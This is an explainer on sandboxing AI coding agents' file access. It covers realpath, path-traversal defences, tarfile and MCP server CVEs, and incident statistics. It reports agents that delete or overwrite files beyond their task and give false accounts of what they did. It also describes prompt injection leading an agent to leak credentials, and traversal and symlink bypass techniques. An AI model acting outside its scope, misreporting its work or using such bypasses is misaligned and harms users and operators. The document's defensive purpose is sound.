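# Filesystem sandboxing for untrusted code: disposable volumes, path resolution with realpath, and path-traversal defences

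## Why agents' code is confined, and the parts of a filesystem sandbox

A filesystem sandbox lets a program read and write files only in one assigned part of a computer's storage. Operators use sandboxes for untrusted code, meaning code whose behaviour nobody has vouched for. An old example is a server that runs students' programs to grade them. A newer one is the AI coding agent, in which a language model writes programs and commands and ordinary software runs them. This code often runs before anyone has read it, and often on a machine that also holds somebody's documents and passwords.

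A service might let customers upload archives of data for an agent to analyse. For job 42, the operator creates the directory `/work/42`, puts the customer's archive in it, and tells the agent to unpack the archive and summarise its contents. The workspace is the directory tree that the code may use, in this case `/work/42` and everything beneath it. The same disk also holds directories that job 42 does not need: `/work/41` and `/work/43`, which belong to other customers' jobs, and `/home/operator/.ssh`, where the operator keeps the keys to other servers.

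### Files, processes and the kernel

A file is a sequence of bytes that the system stores with facts about it, such as its owner and size. A directory is a table of names, each of which refers to a file or another directory. A path is a route through these tables, written as names separated by slashes. For example, `/work/42/sales.csv` starts at the topmost directory, `/`, and passes through `work` and `42` to `sales.csv`. A path without a leading slash starts from the program's current working directory, and `..` means "one level up".

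One file can have several paths. A symbolic link is a file that contains another path, which the system follows when a program uses the link. A hard link is a second directory entry for the same file. It contains no path to follow, and neither entry counts as the original. UT Austin's course slides *Permissions and sandboxing* illustrate the trouble with symbolic links using a link named `exports/latest`, which is inside a code repository but leads to payroll records outside it. A mount also changes where a path leads. It attaches a whole filesystem, such as a second disk or an area of memory, to a directory, and the filesystem's contents then appear under that directory.

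The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the disk, the memory and the network. A process is a running program together with its memory, its open files and the user account under which it runs. A process cannot access the disk directly, so it must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel to open, write or delete a file, for example. The kernel grants or refuses each request. A process can start other processes, which by default inherit its account and restrictions.

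A container is a group of processes to which the kernel shows a separate set of filesystems, processes and network connections. All containers on a machine share that machine's kernel, while a virtual machine is a whole computer imitated in software, with its own kernel. For that reason, *Choose a sandbox environment*, Anthropic's guide for users of its coding agent Claude Code, lists a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation.

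### The agent loop and its two routes to the disk

A language model cannot run anything itself. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) explains that in OpenAI's systems, the model only proposes a tool call, and other software has to execute it. That software is called the harness.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a list of available tools. The model returns either a tool call or a final message, which ends the cycle. The harness carries out each tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. An agent may make hundreds of calls before it finishes. In job 42, the first call might unpack the archive, the second might list the files, and the third might run a Python script that the model has just written to add up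 a column.

Harnesses usually offer two kinds of tool for working with files. A built-in file tool uses the harness's own code to perform one fixed operation, such as reading a file or replacing a passage in it. The path is a separate argument, so the harness can check it against a rule on every call and refuse the call if necessary. A shell tool passes a line of text to the shell, the program that starts other programs. The harness can check little beyond the command's text. The command `python3 analyse.py` names one file, but the script may open a thousand more, and those requests go directly from the process to the kernel.

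A rule on an agent's file-reading tool does not automatically cover the other programs the agent can run, even though both can reach the same files, according to guidance from the University of Vermont. In UT Austin's example, a rule forbids Claude Code's reading tool to open the user's SSH keys (the files used to log in to remote machines), but the agent can still print them with `cat`, an ordinary program for displaying files.

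Harness makers have tried to block harmful commands by matching the command text against lists of forbidden patterns. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, show why this works badly. To prevent deletion, a filter has to catch `rm`, `unlink`, the delete option of `find`, Python's `os.remove` and an open-ended list of equivalents. A permitted program can also do very different things depending on its arguments. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey of 39 papers, cites a test of 1,709 such lists from GitHub in which between 69.0% and 98.6% proved fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

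The operating system is the remaining place to limit shell commands. A permission rule checks only the command's text before it runs, whereas the kernel restricts the running process. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* points out that this kind of restriction holds even when a permitted command does more than its name suggests.

### Where untrusted code comes from

Much of the danger comes from models' own mistakes and requires no attacker. In one report collected by Zhong and colleagues, an agent tried to delete a file named `~`, but the shell expands an unquoted `~` to the user's home directory, so the command deleted that instead. Agents also go beyond the task they were given. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) introduces the term *overeager* for an agent that takes actions outside the scope of a harmless request. In its paired scenarios, Claude Code did so in 0.0% of runs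 when the prompt contained a declaration of consent and in 17.1% when the researchers removed it. *SNARE* (2026) reports overeager actions in 19.51% of benign tasks, ranging from 4.80% to 57.20% across combinations of agent and model. Its scenarios are designed to elicit such behaviour, so the overall rate does not predict how often it occurs in ordinary work, but the range does suggest that the choice of harness and model matters a good deal. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.50% of cases on file-management tasks.

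The second source is text from strangers. A model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it may follow instructions that somebody has hidden in the material, which is called prompt injection. Zhong and colleagues list project files, GitHub issues and web pages among the places where such instructions can be hidden. In one of their cases, text on a web page led an agent to read a file of credentials and send them to an address the attacker controlled. In job 42, the instructions could be in a README file in the customer's archive.

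The third is dependencies, which are packages of other people's code that a program fetches to build or run. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs `cargo build`, Rust's standard build command, on a project with a malicious dependency. The dependency's build script reads the user's SSH key and changes the shell configuration. The model's command and the user's approval were both reasonable, since the command doesn't show what the script does. Job 42 would run the same risk if the archive held an unusual format and the agent installed a package to read it.

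Containment can treat all three sources alike. Rashidi separates a model's decisions from what happens when they reach the operating system, and takes up the argument that designers should count the model as an untrusted component. Even a well-aligned model can run a harmful command if nothing restrains it, and an attacker who has taken over a model still can't carry out an action that the system blocks.

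A threat model is a statement of what an attacker may control and what the defender has to protect. Here, the attacker may control every byte of the uploaded archive, every package the job installs and, through injected text, every command the model issues. The defender has to protect the other jobs, the operator's keys, the system's files, free disk space and the confidentiality of the customer's data. The defender trusts the kernel, the harness and the operator.

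That trust is an assumption, and it has already proved wrong for the harness at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a public hacking contest with a category for coding agents. Contestants demonstrated flaws in all three targets: Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. By Rashidi's account, an entry had to start from something the contestant controlled, such as a web page, a repository or a media file, and exploit a flaw in the agent during ordinary use. Getting the model to produce bad output was not enough to qualify.

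### What 290 reports of misuse contain

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing the filesystem, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, excluding duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Most were GitHub issues (205); the rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US National Vulnerability Database (11). The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61). The researchers classified 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits with a demonstrated attack path, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated effect.

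The researchers first labelled 100 reports by hand and settled their definitions. An AI agent then labelled all 290, so its labels could be compared with the manual ones on the first 100. The researchers reviewed the agent's output by hand and refined the definitions as they went.

The impact figures are based on the 207 incidents and exploits, and each excludes cases where the relevant fact was unknown. Writes, mostly overwriting, account for 44%, deletion for 39% and leaks of secrets for 17%. In one case, an agent copied empty placeholders for files stored in iCloud, then deleted the originals, destroying 110 legal documents. In 42% of cases, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on, to system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) or secrets (13%).

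Recovery was impossible in 40% of cases, with total loss in 23% and partial loss in 17%. Repair took the user substantial effort in another 29% and was easy in 31%. The agent seldom gave a useful warning. In 68% of cases it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account of what had happened.

The analysis of causes covers all 290 reports, and one report can have several causes.

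| Role | Reports | Main failures |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130); user's instructions not followed (56); prompt injection (21) |
| Harness | 218 | Guardrail failures (147), including shell commands that bypass rules on built-in tools (77); rigid policies (130) |
| User | 105 | Automatic approval of every action (80); approval prompts that did not show a command's effects (31) |

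The harness figure, three quarters of the reports, fits the account of the shell above. It is probably also partly due to where the reports came from, since many of the GitHub issues were filed in the harness makers' own trackers, where people go to complain about the harness. The user figure reflects less badly on users than it might seem to, because some of them switch on what they call YOLO mode, which approves everything, to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

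These numbers don't measure how often agents fail per use, because people publicly report the harm they notice and nobody counted the sessions that went well. Silent leaks are probably rare in the collection for the same reason. In 8% of the cases where the user's awareness was known, the user never noticed the harm, and security researchers uncovered it. Claude Code may have the most reports as much because of its number of users and open issue tracker as because of its behaviour. The collection does show that these kinds of harm occur across many products and that a substantial share of them are permanent.

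### The five parts of the containment

Throwaway storage deals with overwriting and deletion, which together make up 83% of the impact cases. The operator creates a disposable volume for job 42, copies the archive into it and destroys the volume when the job ends, so any damage the agent does to the files affects only a copy. Destroying the volume also prevents anything the code left there from reaching the next job. Zhong and colleagues propose a similar idea, a filesystem named YoloFS that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them.

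Path confinement protects files outside the project, such as neighbouring jobs' files and the operator's keys, from the tools that the harness controls. Before a built-in tool opens a file for job 42, the harness resolves the path and refuses it if it leads outside `/work/42`, whether through `..` or through a link that came with the archive.

A size cap enforces a limit on how many bytes or files a task may store, which protects the disk that all jobs share. One of the 290 reports describes a background agent whose automatic "yes" answers produced an output file of 851 GB and filled the disk without warning. On the shared server, a file like that in `/work/42` would leave jobs 41 and 43 with no room to write.

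Blocking egress, the traffic that leaves the sandbox for the network, guards against leaks. A backup can't undo a leak, such as a stolen password. Xu and colleagues add that a container with unrestricted internet access can also reach sensitive internal systems or those of third parties, so blocking egress protects more than the customer's data.

The last part of the sandbox is limited privileges. The processes of job 42 run under an account with minimal rights, see only the files they need and can make only a limited range of system calls. These limits also apply to access through the shell, where the harness cannot check each access, and they hinder code that tries to lift the other restrictions. The parts depend on one another. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that without network isolation a compromised agent could send out files such as SSH keys, and that without filesystem isolation it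 could plant a backdoor in system resources and so regain network access.

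## How a path leads to a file, and what realpath computes

Before a harness can refuse a path that leads outside `/work/42`, it has to find out where the path leads. That depends on the links and mounts on the disk as well as the path's text. Programs therefore compute a canonical path, which is the absolute path left after resolving every symbolic link, `.` and `..` against the disk. The standard function for this is `realpath`. It follows the steps the kernel would take to resolve the path, so its result can be wrong if the kernel would resolve the path differently.

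### The kernel's walk along a path

The Linux manual page *path_resolution(7)* describes how the kernel resolves a path. The kernel splits the path at its slashes into components and handles them from left to right, looking up each one in the current lookup directory.

For a path with a leading slash, the walk starts at the root directory of the process. A relative path, which has no leading slash, starts at the current working directory unless the program gives the kernel another open directory to start from. The root directory is usually the top of the whole file hierarchy, but each process inherits its root from its parent, and the `chroot` system call can change it. A process may also have a private set of mounts. The same path, `/work/42/sales.csv`, can therefore lead to one file for the harness and another for a process inside a container.

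For every component except the last, the kernel checks that the process has permission to search the lookup directory, then looks for the name there. If the name is missing, the walk fails with `ENOENT`. If the name belongs to an ordinary file, the walk fails with `ENOTDIR`, since a file can't contain other entries. If it belongs to a directory, that directory becomes the new lookup directory.

When a path component is a symbolic link, the kernel resolves the path stored in the link and then continues with the remaining components. It resolves a relative link from the directory that holds the link, so moving a link that contains `../b` to another directory can change its target. Links can lead to other links or back to themselves. To prevent endless loops, Linux follows at most 40 links for one path and then returns `ELOOP`. Kernels before version 4.2 also limited how deeply links could nest,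 at first to 5 levels and then, starting with version 2.6.18, to 8 levels.

The component `..` refers to the parent of the current lookup directory. The root has no directory above it, so `/..` is the same as `/`, and extra `..` components in a path leave the lookup at the root without causing an error.

A mount can change where a path leads without changing the path's text. If the operator mounts a separate volume on `/work/42`, looking up `42` in `/work` leads to the top directory of that volume, and the original directory's contents can no longer be reached under that name. A mount by itself does not stop a path from leaving the volume, because `..` in the volume's top directory leads to `/work`, which is on a different filesystem.

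The kernel handles the last component of a path differently from the others. It may be a file or a directory, or it may not exist yet, because the system call may be about to create it. If it is a symbolic link, the call determines whether the kernel follows it. `stat` reports on the file at the end of the link, `lstat` reports on the link itself, and deletion removes the link and leaves its target alone. If `/work/42/latest` is a link, a harness that resolves it and then deletes the resolved path would delete the target instead of the link. A trailing slash forces the kernel to treat the preceding component as a directory and to follow it if it is a link.

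### Tidying the text and consulting the disk

Lexical normalisation simplifies a path as text, without looking at the disk. It removes each `.` and cancels each `..` against the name before it. Suppose `/work/42/a` is a symbolic link to `/data/b/c`, and a tool receives the path `/work/42/a/../x`. Lexical normalisation removes `a/..` and leaves `/work/42/x`, which is inside the workspace. But the kernel follows `a` to `/data/b/c`, goes up one level to `/data/b`, and opens `/data/b/x`.

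A check on the normalised text can also refuse a harmless request. If `/work/42/deep` links to `/work/42/p/q/r`, then `/work/42/deep/../../s` normalises to `/work/s`, which is outside the workspace, but the kernel opens `/work/42/p/s`, which is inside.

Python's `os.path.normpath` may change the meaning of a path that contains symbolic links, according to its documentation. `os.path.abspath` joins the path to the working directory and, on most platforms, runs `normpath` on the result, so the absolute path it returns may not be canonical.

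Whether `..` cancels a link also depends on the operating system. *tarfile.data_filter* (Viktorin and Smith, 2026), a change to Python's archive code, includes a test for this. The test makes a link named `current` that points to the directory containing it, creates a file through the path `current/../file`, and checks where the file lands. Windows removes `current\..` from the path before resolving the link, so the file lands beside the link. Linux and other POSIX systems (those that follow the common Unix standard) resolve the link first, so the file lands one level higher. A path check that works on one system can therefore be wrong on the other.

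### The algorithm, traced on a link to a link

The function below is a simplified `realpath` for Linux. `done` holds the part of the path already resolved, and `todo` holds the remaining components.

```
realpath(path):
    if path is empty: fail (ENOENT)
    if path starts with "/": done = "/"
    else:                    done = current working directory
    todo  = components of path
    links = 0

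    while todo is not empty:
        name = take the first component from todo
        if name is "" or ".": continue
        if name is "..":
            done = parent of done        (the parent of "/" is "/")
            continue
        next = done with name appended
        if next does not exist: fail (ENOENT)
        if next is a symbolic link:
            links = links + 1
            if links > 40: fail (ELOOP)
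            target = content of the link
            if target starts with "/": done = "/"
            put the components of target at the front of todo
        else if next is not a directory and todo is not empty:
            fail (ENOTDIR)
        else:
            done = next

    return done
```

Like lexical normalisation, the function handles `..` by removing the last name. This is correct here because the function replaces each symbolic link with its target before moving to the next component, so `done` never contains a link. If it did, the next `..` could lead to the wrong place.

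Suppose the archive for job 42 contains a link `in` with the content `new`, and a second link `new` with the content `../../data/b`. The agent asks for `/work/42/in/sales.csv`.

| Component | What the disk holds | `done` afterwards | `todo` afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| `work` | directory | `/work` | `42`, `in`, `sales.csv` |
| `42` | directory | `/work/42` | `in`, `sales.csv` |
| `in` | link to `new` | `/work/42` | `new`, `sales.csv` |
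| `new` | link to `../../data/b` | `/work/42` | `..`, `..`, `data`, `b`, `sales.csv` |
| `..` | parent | `/work` | `..`, `data`, `b`, `sales.csv` |
| `..` | parent | `/` | `data`, `b`, `sales.csv` |
| `data` | directory | `/data` | `b`, `sales.csv` |
| `b` | directory | `/data/b` | `sales.csv` |
| `sales.csv` | file | `/data/b/sales.csv` | (empty) |

The result, `/data/b/sales.csv`, is outside the workspace, although the requested path contains no `..` and begins with `/work/42`. A harness can now compare the canonical path with the workspace and refuse the request.

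Python's own implementation of `realpath` also inspects components with `lstat` and reads links with `readlink`. By default it has no 40-link limit, and it detects loops by recording which links it has begun to resolve. It can therefore return a canonical path for a chain of 41 links that the kernel would not follow. This does little harm, because any attempt to open the original path still fails.

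### Strict and non-strict modes, and files that do not exist yet

According to its manual page, *realpath(3)*, the C library's version returns an absolute path free of symbolic links, `.` and `..`, or fails. It fails if the named file does not exist, which makes it awkward for an agent's file-writing tool. If the agent asks to create `/work/42/summary.txt`, calling the function on that path fails because the file does not exist yet.

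By default, Python's realpath resolves a path up to the first component that causes an error and appends the rest unchanged. The error may be a missing file, a loop, or a directory that the process has no permission to search. Python's documentation warns that the result may then still contain links. The function does not report the error to the caller.

Python 3.10 added a `strict` parameter to `realpath`, which lets the caller choose a stricter mode. Python 3.14 added the value `ALLOW_MISSING`, and Python's *Support all-but-last mode in os.path.realpath()* describes another value, `ALL_BUT_LAST`, for the common case of a new file in an existing directory.

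| Function and mode | Last component missing | Earlier component missing | Any other error | Can links remain in the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C `realpath` | fails | fails | fails | no |
| Python, default | keeps the name | keeps the name | keeps the name | yes |
| Python, `strict=True` | fails | fails | fails | no |
| Python, `ALL_BUT_LAST` | keeps the name | fails | fails | no |
| Python, `ALLOW_MISSING` | keeps the name | keeps the name | fails | no |

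Where only the strict version is available, programmers often resolve the parent directory and append the new name. This fails when the name belongs to a dangling link, a symbolic link whose target does not exist. Suppose the customer's archive contains a link `/work/42/summary.txt` that points to `/data/new.txt`, which does not exist yet. Python's `os.path.exists` returns false for dangling links, so the harness treats `summary.txt` as a new name, resolves `/work/42`, and approves the path. An ordinary open for writing then follows the link and creates `/data/new.txt`. Checking with `os.path.lexists` would have detected the link, because it returns true even for dangling links. `realpath` with `ALLOW_MISSING` also handles this case correctly, since it follows the link and returns `/data/new.txt`.

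With `ALLOW_MISSING`, Python's `realpath` checks the disk for components that exist but normalises missing ones as text. If `/work/42/new` does not exist, it shortens `/work/42/new/../x` to `/work/42/x`, whereas the kernel rejects the original path because it cannot walk through a missing directory. If somebody later creates `new` as a link, the original path can lead elsewhere.

### Files with more than one canonical path

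A canonical path contains no symbolic links, but it may not be the only path to the file. If `/work/42/notes.txt` and `/home/operator/notes.txt` are hard links to the same file, `realpath` correctly returns `/work/42/notes.txt` when given that path, because a hard link doesn't contain another path to follow. Writing to `/work/42/notes.txt` still changes the operator's file.

Python's `samefile` checks whether two paths lead to the same file by comparing their device numbers and i-node numbers. An i-node is the record in which a filesystem keeps a file's details. The caller must already know which two paths to compare, because neither number gives the file's other names. The filesystem's count of names for each file is a little more useful, since a count above one shows that another name exists, though not where. It is better to stop a hard link when it is created, so an archive extractor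 has to check hard links as well as symbolic ones. A separate volume for each job is a stronger safeguard, because a hard link cannot cross from one filesystem to another.

Bind mounts cause similar trouble for whole directory trees, because they make an existing directory appear at a second path. If the operator mounts a package cache shared by all jobs at `/work/42/cache`, `realpath` treats it as an ordinary directory inside the workspace. An agent that clears the cache would delete files that jobs 41 and 43 are using. Python's `ismount` may not detect the mount, since it mainly checks whether a directory and its parent are on different devices, and with a bind mount within one filesystem they are on the same device. Creating mounts normally requires special privileges, so the untrusted code is unlikely to have made this one. The operator has to keep track of what the sandbox's configuration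 attaches to the workspace.

Linux uses the `/proc` directory to present information about running processes as if it were files. Some of its entries are unusual links. For example, `/proc/123/root` leads to the root directory of process 123, and `/proc/123/fd/3` leads to one of its open files. A program that reads such a link gets a piece of text, but the kernel ignores that text when it follows the link and goes straight to the directory or file.

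If process 123 runs in a container, reading the link `/proc/123/root` may return just `/`. A `realpath` that works by reading links would then resolve `/proc/123/root/etc/hosts` to `/etc/hosts` on the host, while the kernel opens the container's file. For an open file that has since been deleted, the link returns the old path followed by "(deleted)". No file on disk has that name, although the kernel can still reach the contents. `/proc/self` leads to a different place for each process, so a harness and the program it starts can resolve the same path differently. An agent's file tool seldom needs paths that pass through `/proc`, and refusing them is simpler than interpreting them.

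### Paths too long to write down: CVE-2025-4517

Linux limits the length of a path, usually to 4,096 bytes, and returns `ENAMETOOLONG` when a program exceeds it. The limit applies to the text that a program passes to the kernel, but the route this text describes can be longer. For example, a short path may run through several short-named links, each leading to a directory with a very long name. The kernel can follow such a path because it only has to keep track of the directory it has reached, whereas `realpath` has to write out the whole route as its result.

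This difference lay behind CVE-2025-4517, a flaw in Python's `tarfile` module. Tar archives can contain links and paths with `..`, so Python offers extraction filters that inspect each entry before the module writes it. Python's June 2025 announcement, *Multiple CVEs (1 CRITICAL, 3 HIGH, 1 MODERATE) affecting the tarfile module*, rated this flaw critical because it allowed writes anywhere outside the extraction directory, even with the `data` filter. Unfiltered extraction already allowed such writes, so the flaw mattered most to people who had chosen to filter and to users of Python 3.14, where `data` is the default.

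For each entry, the filter joined the entry's name to the destination directory, called `realpath` in its default mode, and checked that the result was inside the destination. This assumed that `realpath` had resolved every link. A malicious archive could prevent that by first creating links that made a short path expand beyond the length limit. After that, `realpath` got an error whenever it tried to inspect a component, but in its default mode it ignored the error and appended the remaining names unchanged. If one of those names was a link leading upwards, it appeared in the result as an ordinary name inside the destination, so the filter approved the entry. The kernel could still resolve the path, and it followed the link out of the destination. GCVE's *CVE-2025-4517* (2025), a record in a public vulnerability database, calls the flaw a "realpath overflow".

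*Normalize link targets in tarfile, add os.path.realpath(strict='allow_missing')*, by Langa, Viktorin and colleagues, fixes the problem. The filter could not switch to `strict=True`, because most of the files in an archive do not exist before extraction. The developers therefore created `ALLOW_MISSING` and used it for the destination, each entry and each link's target. Missing files are still accepted, but a path that is too long now raises an error and the filter rejects the entry, as a security check must when it cannot resolve a path.

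For users who could not upgrade at once, the announcement included a few lines of code to reject archives with `..` in their links. The first version checked hard links but not symbolic ones. It also split each link's target only at the last slash, so it would miss the `..` parts in `../../x`. Python's correction came within half an hour.

To close a related flaw, Langa and colleagues had made the filter run `normpath` on each link's target before writing the link, but the filter still checked the original target. Viktorin and Smith explain that an archive could exploit the difference by including a link to a deep path that did not exist, then another link whose target was the first link's name followed by several `..` parts. `realpath` followed the first link into the deep path before applying the `..` parts, so the result stayed inside the destination. `normpath` cancelled the first link's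 name against the first `..`, and the remaining `..` parts led outside the destination. Viktorin and Smith's change makes the filter check the same text that it writes to disk. It also handles links with a trailing slash or an empty name, which matches Ulbrych's (2026) account of CVE-2026-7774 in *tarfile.data_filter path traversal bypass allows writing outside the extraction directory*.

CVE-2026-11940 followed later the same month, and Python's *tarfile extraction filter bypass allows escaping the destination directory* (2026) rates it as high severity. The filter checked a relative symbolic link at its location in the archive, but the extractor could recreate the link in a directory higher in the tree. From there, the same number of `..` parts led outside the destination.

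Python's own developers needed several attempts to make these checks agree with the kernel, which is a good reason not to write such a filter from scratch. Their difficulty also supports the advice Langa and colleagues added to the documentation, to disallow symbolic links where they serve no purpose. An archive of sales figures for job 42 doesn't need them, and without links most of the cases above cannot arise.

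### What a canonical path proves

A successful strict call to `realpath` proves only that a path led to a particular location for the calling process while the function was running. The file may have other names, and a process with a different root directory may not reach the same file by that path. The result can also become outdated. Opening the canonical path instead of the original avoids the links that `realpath` has already resolved, but the kernel walks the new path from the beginning, and another process may have replaced one of its directories with a link by then.

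## Directory traversal and the test that a path lies inside the workspace

Directory traversal, or path traversal, means using a path to reach a file outside the directory to which a program meant to restrict access. MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses lists it as CWE-22. The definition, reproduced in *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025), describes a program that builds a path from outside input and intends it to stay beneath a restricted directory, but fails to neutralise the elements that lead elsewhere. For an agent's file tool, the outside input is the path in the model's tool call, and the restricted directory is the workspace. To prevent traversal, the harness checks that the canonical path is the workspace or lies beneath it, which is called a containment test.

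### The forms that traversal takes

The simplest directory traversal uses `..`. If the agent in job 42 asks for `../43/sales.csv` and the harness appends this to `/work/42`, the kernel opens another customer's file. An absolute path can also escape the workspace, because many path-joining functions discard the left part when the right part is absolute. In Python, joining `/work/42` with `/etc/passwd` gives `/etc/passwd`.

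`../` may be encoded as `%2e%2e%2f` in a web address, so a check that runs before the program decodes the address will miss it. Windows accepts a backslash as well as a slash between names in a path. Some programs try to make a path safe by deleting every `../` from the text, but a single pass turns `....//` into `../`.

A symbolic link can lead out of the workspace even when the requested path looks harmless. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to agent tools, lists tools that follow links without checking them and tools that check a path before resolving it.

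The names inside an archive are also paths. An archive can hold an entry called `../43/sales.csv`, and an extractor that doesn't check the name joins it to the destination directory and writes the file outside that directory. The security company Snyk publicised this vulnerability as Zip Slip in June 2018, after finding it in a large number of projects. It was most common in Java, where programmers often wrote their own extraction loops.

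### How common it is

Path traversal ranks sixth in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, down from fifth the year before. Ten of the path traversal flaws that MITRE analysed for the list also appear in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited.

Most of the recent measurements for agents concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a harness offer a model tools provided by other programs, called MCP servers. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a server on the user's own machine normally runs with all of the user's file permissions. The user may have to approve each call, but that approval does not restrict which files the server then opens.

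*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) narrowed 119 published records down to 24 confirmed flaws in MCP software by February 2026. Most of them were command injection, path traversal or remote code execution. Estimates of how many servers have such flaws vary widely, because researchers count different things:

- CloudTweaks (2026) reports a survey by the security company Endor Labs of servers that use file operations prone to traversal, whether or not the servers check their paths properly.
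- Huang and colleagues used a language model to look for faulty path handling in source code, then ran selected candidates to see whether they really leaked a file.
- Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* estimates how many code repositories contain an exploitable flaw of any kind.
- Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, counted flaws that they could trigger through a working agent. They looked for path traversal, command injection and requests to network addresses of the attacker's choosing.

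| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Endor Labs, via CloudTweaks | Servers with traversal-prone operations | 82% of 2,614 |
| Huang and colleagues, code scan | Servers with a suspected path flaw | 2,818 of 4,292 |
| Huang and colleagues, tests | Cases confirmed by running the tool | 150 |
| Trend Micro | Repositories with any exploitable flaw (estimate) | 3.1–8.6% of over 19,000 |
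| Sun and colleagues | Confirmed flaws of three kinds | 106 in 39,884 repositories |

Huang and colleagues probably flagged a much larger share of servers than an attacker could exploit. Some of their findings concern web addresses and expose no local files. But their 150 confirmed cases are an undercount, because they could test only servers that ran on their own machines and mostly looked for tools that return a file's contents. Traversal is clearly a common mistake in this software, but nobody has a good figure for the share of servers affected.

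The scan produced 10,304 findings. In 36.4% of them the code had no path check, and in 61.6% it had a check that an attacker might bypass. But only 38 of the 150 confirmed cases involved bypassing a check. Perhaps the scan flagged imperfect checks too readily, or such checks are harder to bypass in practice. In 144 of the confirmed cases, a plain path was enough for the attack.

Models make the same mistake when they write code. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) includes a program from Google's Gemini that builds a file's path by adding the requested name after `images/`, with no check. For the same prompt, IBM's watsonx used a library function that rejects paths outside the directory. The researchers chose this pair as an illustration, so it does not show how often either model avoids the mistake. Trend Micro found signs of AI-written code in 42.6% of the vulnerable repositories that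 its researchers classified by hand. It calls this share disproportionate, but the figure is hard to interpret without the corresponding share for all the repositories.

### Building the containment test

The harness first joins the requested path to the workspace path, so that a relative path starts there and not in the directory where the harness is running. It then computes the canonical path with `realpath`. It must also resolve the workspace's own path this way. On macOS, for instance, `/tmp` is a link to `/private/tmp`, so a harness that resolved only the requested path would refuse every file in a workspace under `/tmp`.

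The next step is to compare the two canonical paths. Many programs check whether the file's path begins with the workspace's path as a string, which fails when one directory's name begins with another's. For example, `/work/42/sales.csv` begins with `/work/4`, so this check would let job 4 read job 42's files. A correct comparison checks each component in turn and rejects this path at the second one, because `42` is not `4`. Adding a slash to the workspace's path also works in most cases, since `/work/42/sales.csv` does not begin with `/work/4/`, but the programmer then has to make exceptions for the workspace directory itself and for any path that already ends in a slash.

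If any of these steps produces an error, the harness has to refuse the request. The following Python code (for version 3.14 or later) does all of this:

```python
import os
from pathlib import Path

class OutsideWorkspace(Exception):
    pass

def resolve_inside(workspace, requested):
    root = os.path.realpath(workspace, strict=True)
    joined = os.path.join(root, requested)
    target = os.path.realpath(joined, strict=os.path.ALLOW_MISSING)
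    if not Path(target).is_relative_to(root):
        raise OutsideWorkspace(requested)
    return target
```

`ALLOW_MISSING` lets the agent name a file it is about to create, but any other failure raises an error. `is_relative_to` compares only the text of the paths, by whole components, which is safe here because `realpath` has already resolved the symbolic links. The caller must open the path that the function returns, since the original path may still contain links.

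For job 42, the function gives these results:

| Requested path | Canonical path | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `sales.csv` | `/work/42/sales.csv` | accepted |
| `../42/sales.csv` | `/work/42/sales.csv` | accepted |
| `../43/sales.csv` | `/work/43/sales.csv` | refused |
| `../420/sales.csv` | `/work/420/sales.csv` | refused, though a prefix check would accept it |
| `/etc/passwd` | `/etc/passwd` | refused |
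| `in/sales.csv`, where `in` leads to `/data/b` | `/data/b/sales.csv` | refused |
| `summary.txt`, a dangling link to `/data/new.txt` | `/data/new.txt` | refused |
| `..%2f43%2fsales.csv` | `/work/42/..%2f43%2fsales.csv` | accepted as an odd but harmless filename |

The last of these paths becomes dangerous if another part of the program decodes it after the test. Sun and colleagues point out that a confinement check works only if it comes after every transformation of the path. These transformations include decoding, replacing `~` with the home directory and filling in variables.

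Deleting a symbolic link should remove only the link, but the function above returns the link's target. A deletion tool should therefore refuse paths whose final component is `.` or `..`, run the test on the parent directory, and append the final component unchanged to the result. It should also refuse to delete the workspace itself, which the test accepts.

Model Context Protocol's *path_security* documents a similar function, `safe_join`, in the official Python library for MCP servers. It refuses all absolute paths, whereas the code above accepts those that lead into the workspace. It also resolves paths in Python's default mode, which ignores errors and was the weak point in CVE-2025-4517. The danger is smaller here because `safe_join` returns the resolved path for the caller to open, while `tarfile` checked one path and opened another. Huang and colleagues found no such function in the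 TypeScript library, so developers of TypeScript servers have to write their own. In the scan, JavaScript and TypeScript projects accounted for 57–63% of the findings in each category of faulty check.

Neither function prevents another process from changing a directory after the test but before the file is opened. The next section covers this race.

### Two flaws in the MCP Filesystem server

The Filesystem server is one of the MCP project's reference servers, which other developers use as models. It gives an agent tools for reading and writing files only in directories that the user lists. *EscapeRoute* describes two ways out of those directories, which Elad Beber found for the security company Cymulate. He discovered and reported them on 30 March 2025. The maintainers acknowledged the report on 1 May and released a patch on 1 July.

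CVE-2025-53110 was a prefix-matching flaw in which the server accepted any path whose text began with an allowed directory's path, so permission for `/work/4` would also have covered `/work/42`.

CVE-2025-53109 involved symbolic links. The server did resolve links and did notice when one led outside, but its error handling then discarded that result. In simplified form, the code worked like this:

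```
try:
    real = realpath(path)
    if real is outside the allowed directories:
        raise an "access denied" error
    return real
on any error:
    parent = realpath(directory part of path)
    if parent is outside the allowed directories:
        raise an "access denied" error
    return path
```

The second half was meant to handle new files, on which `realpath` fails, by checking the parent directory. But the handler caught every error, including the one the server threw a few lines earlier to refuse the request.

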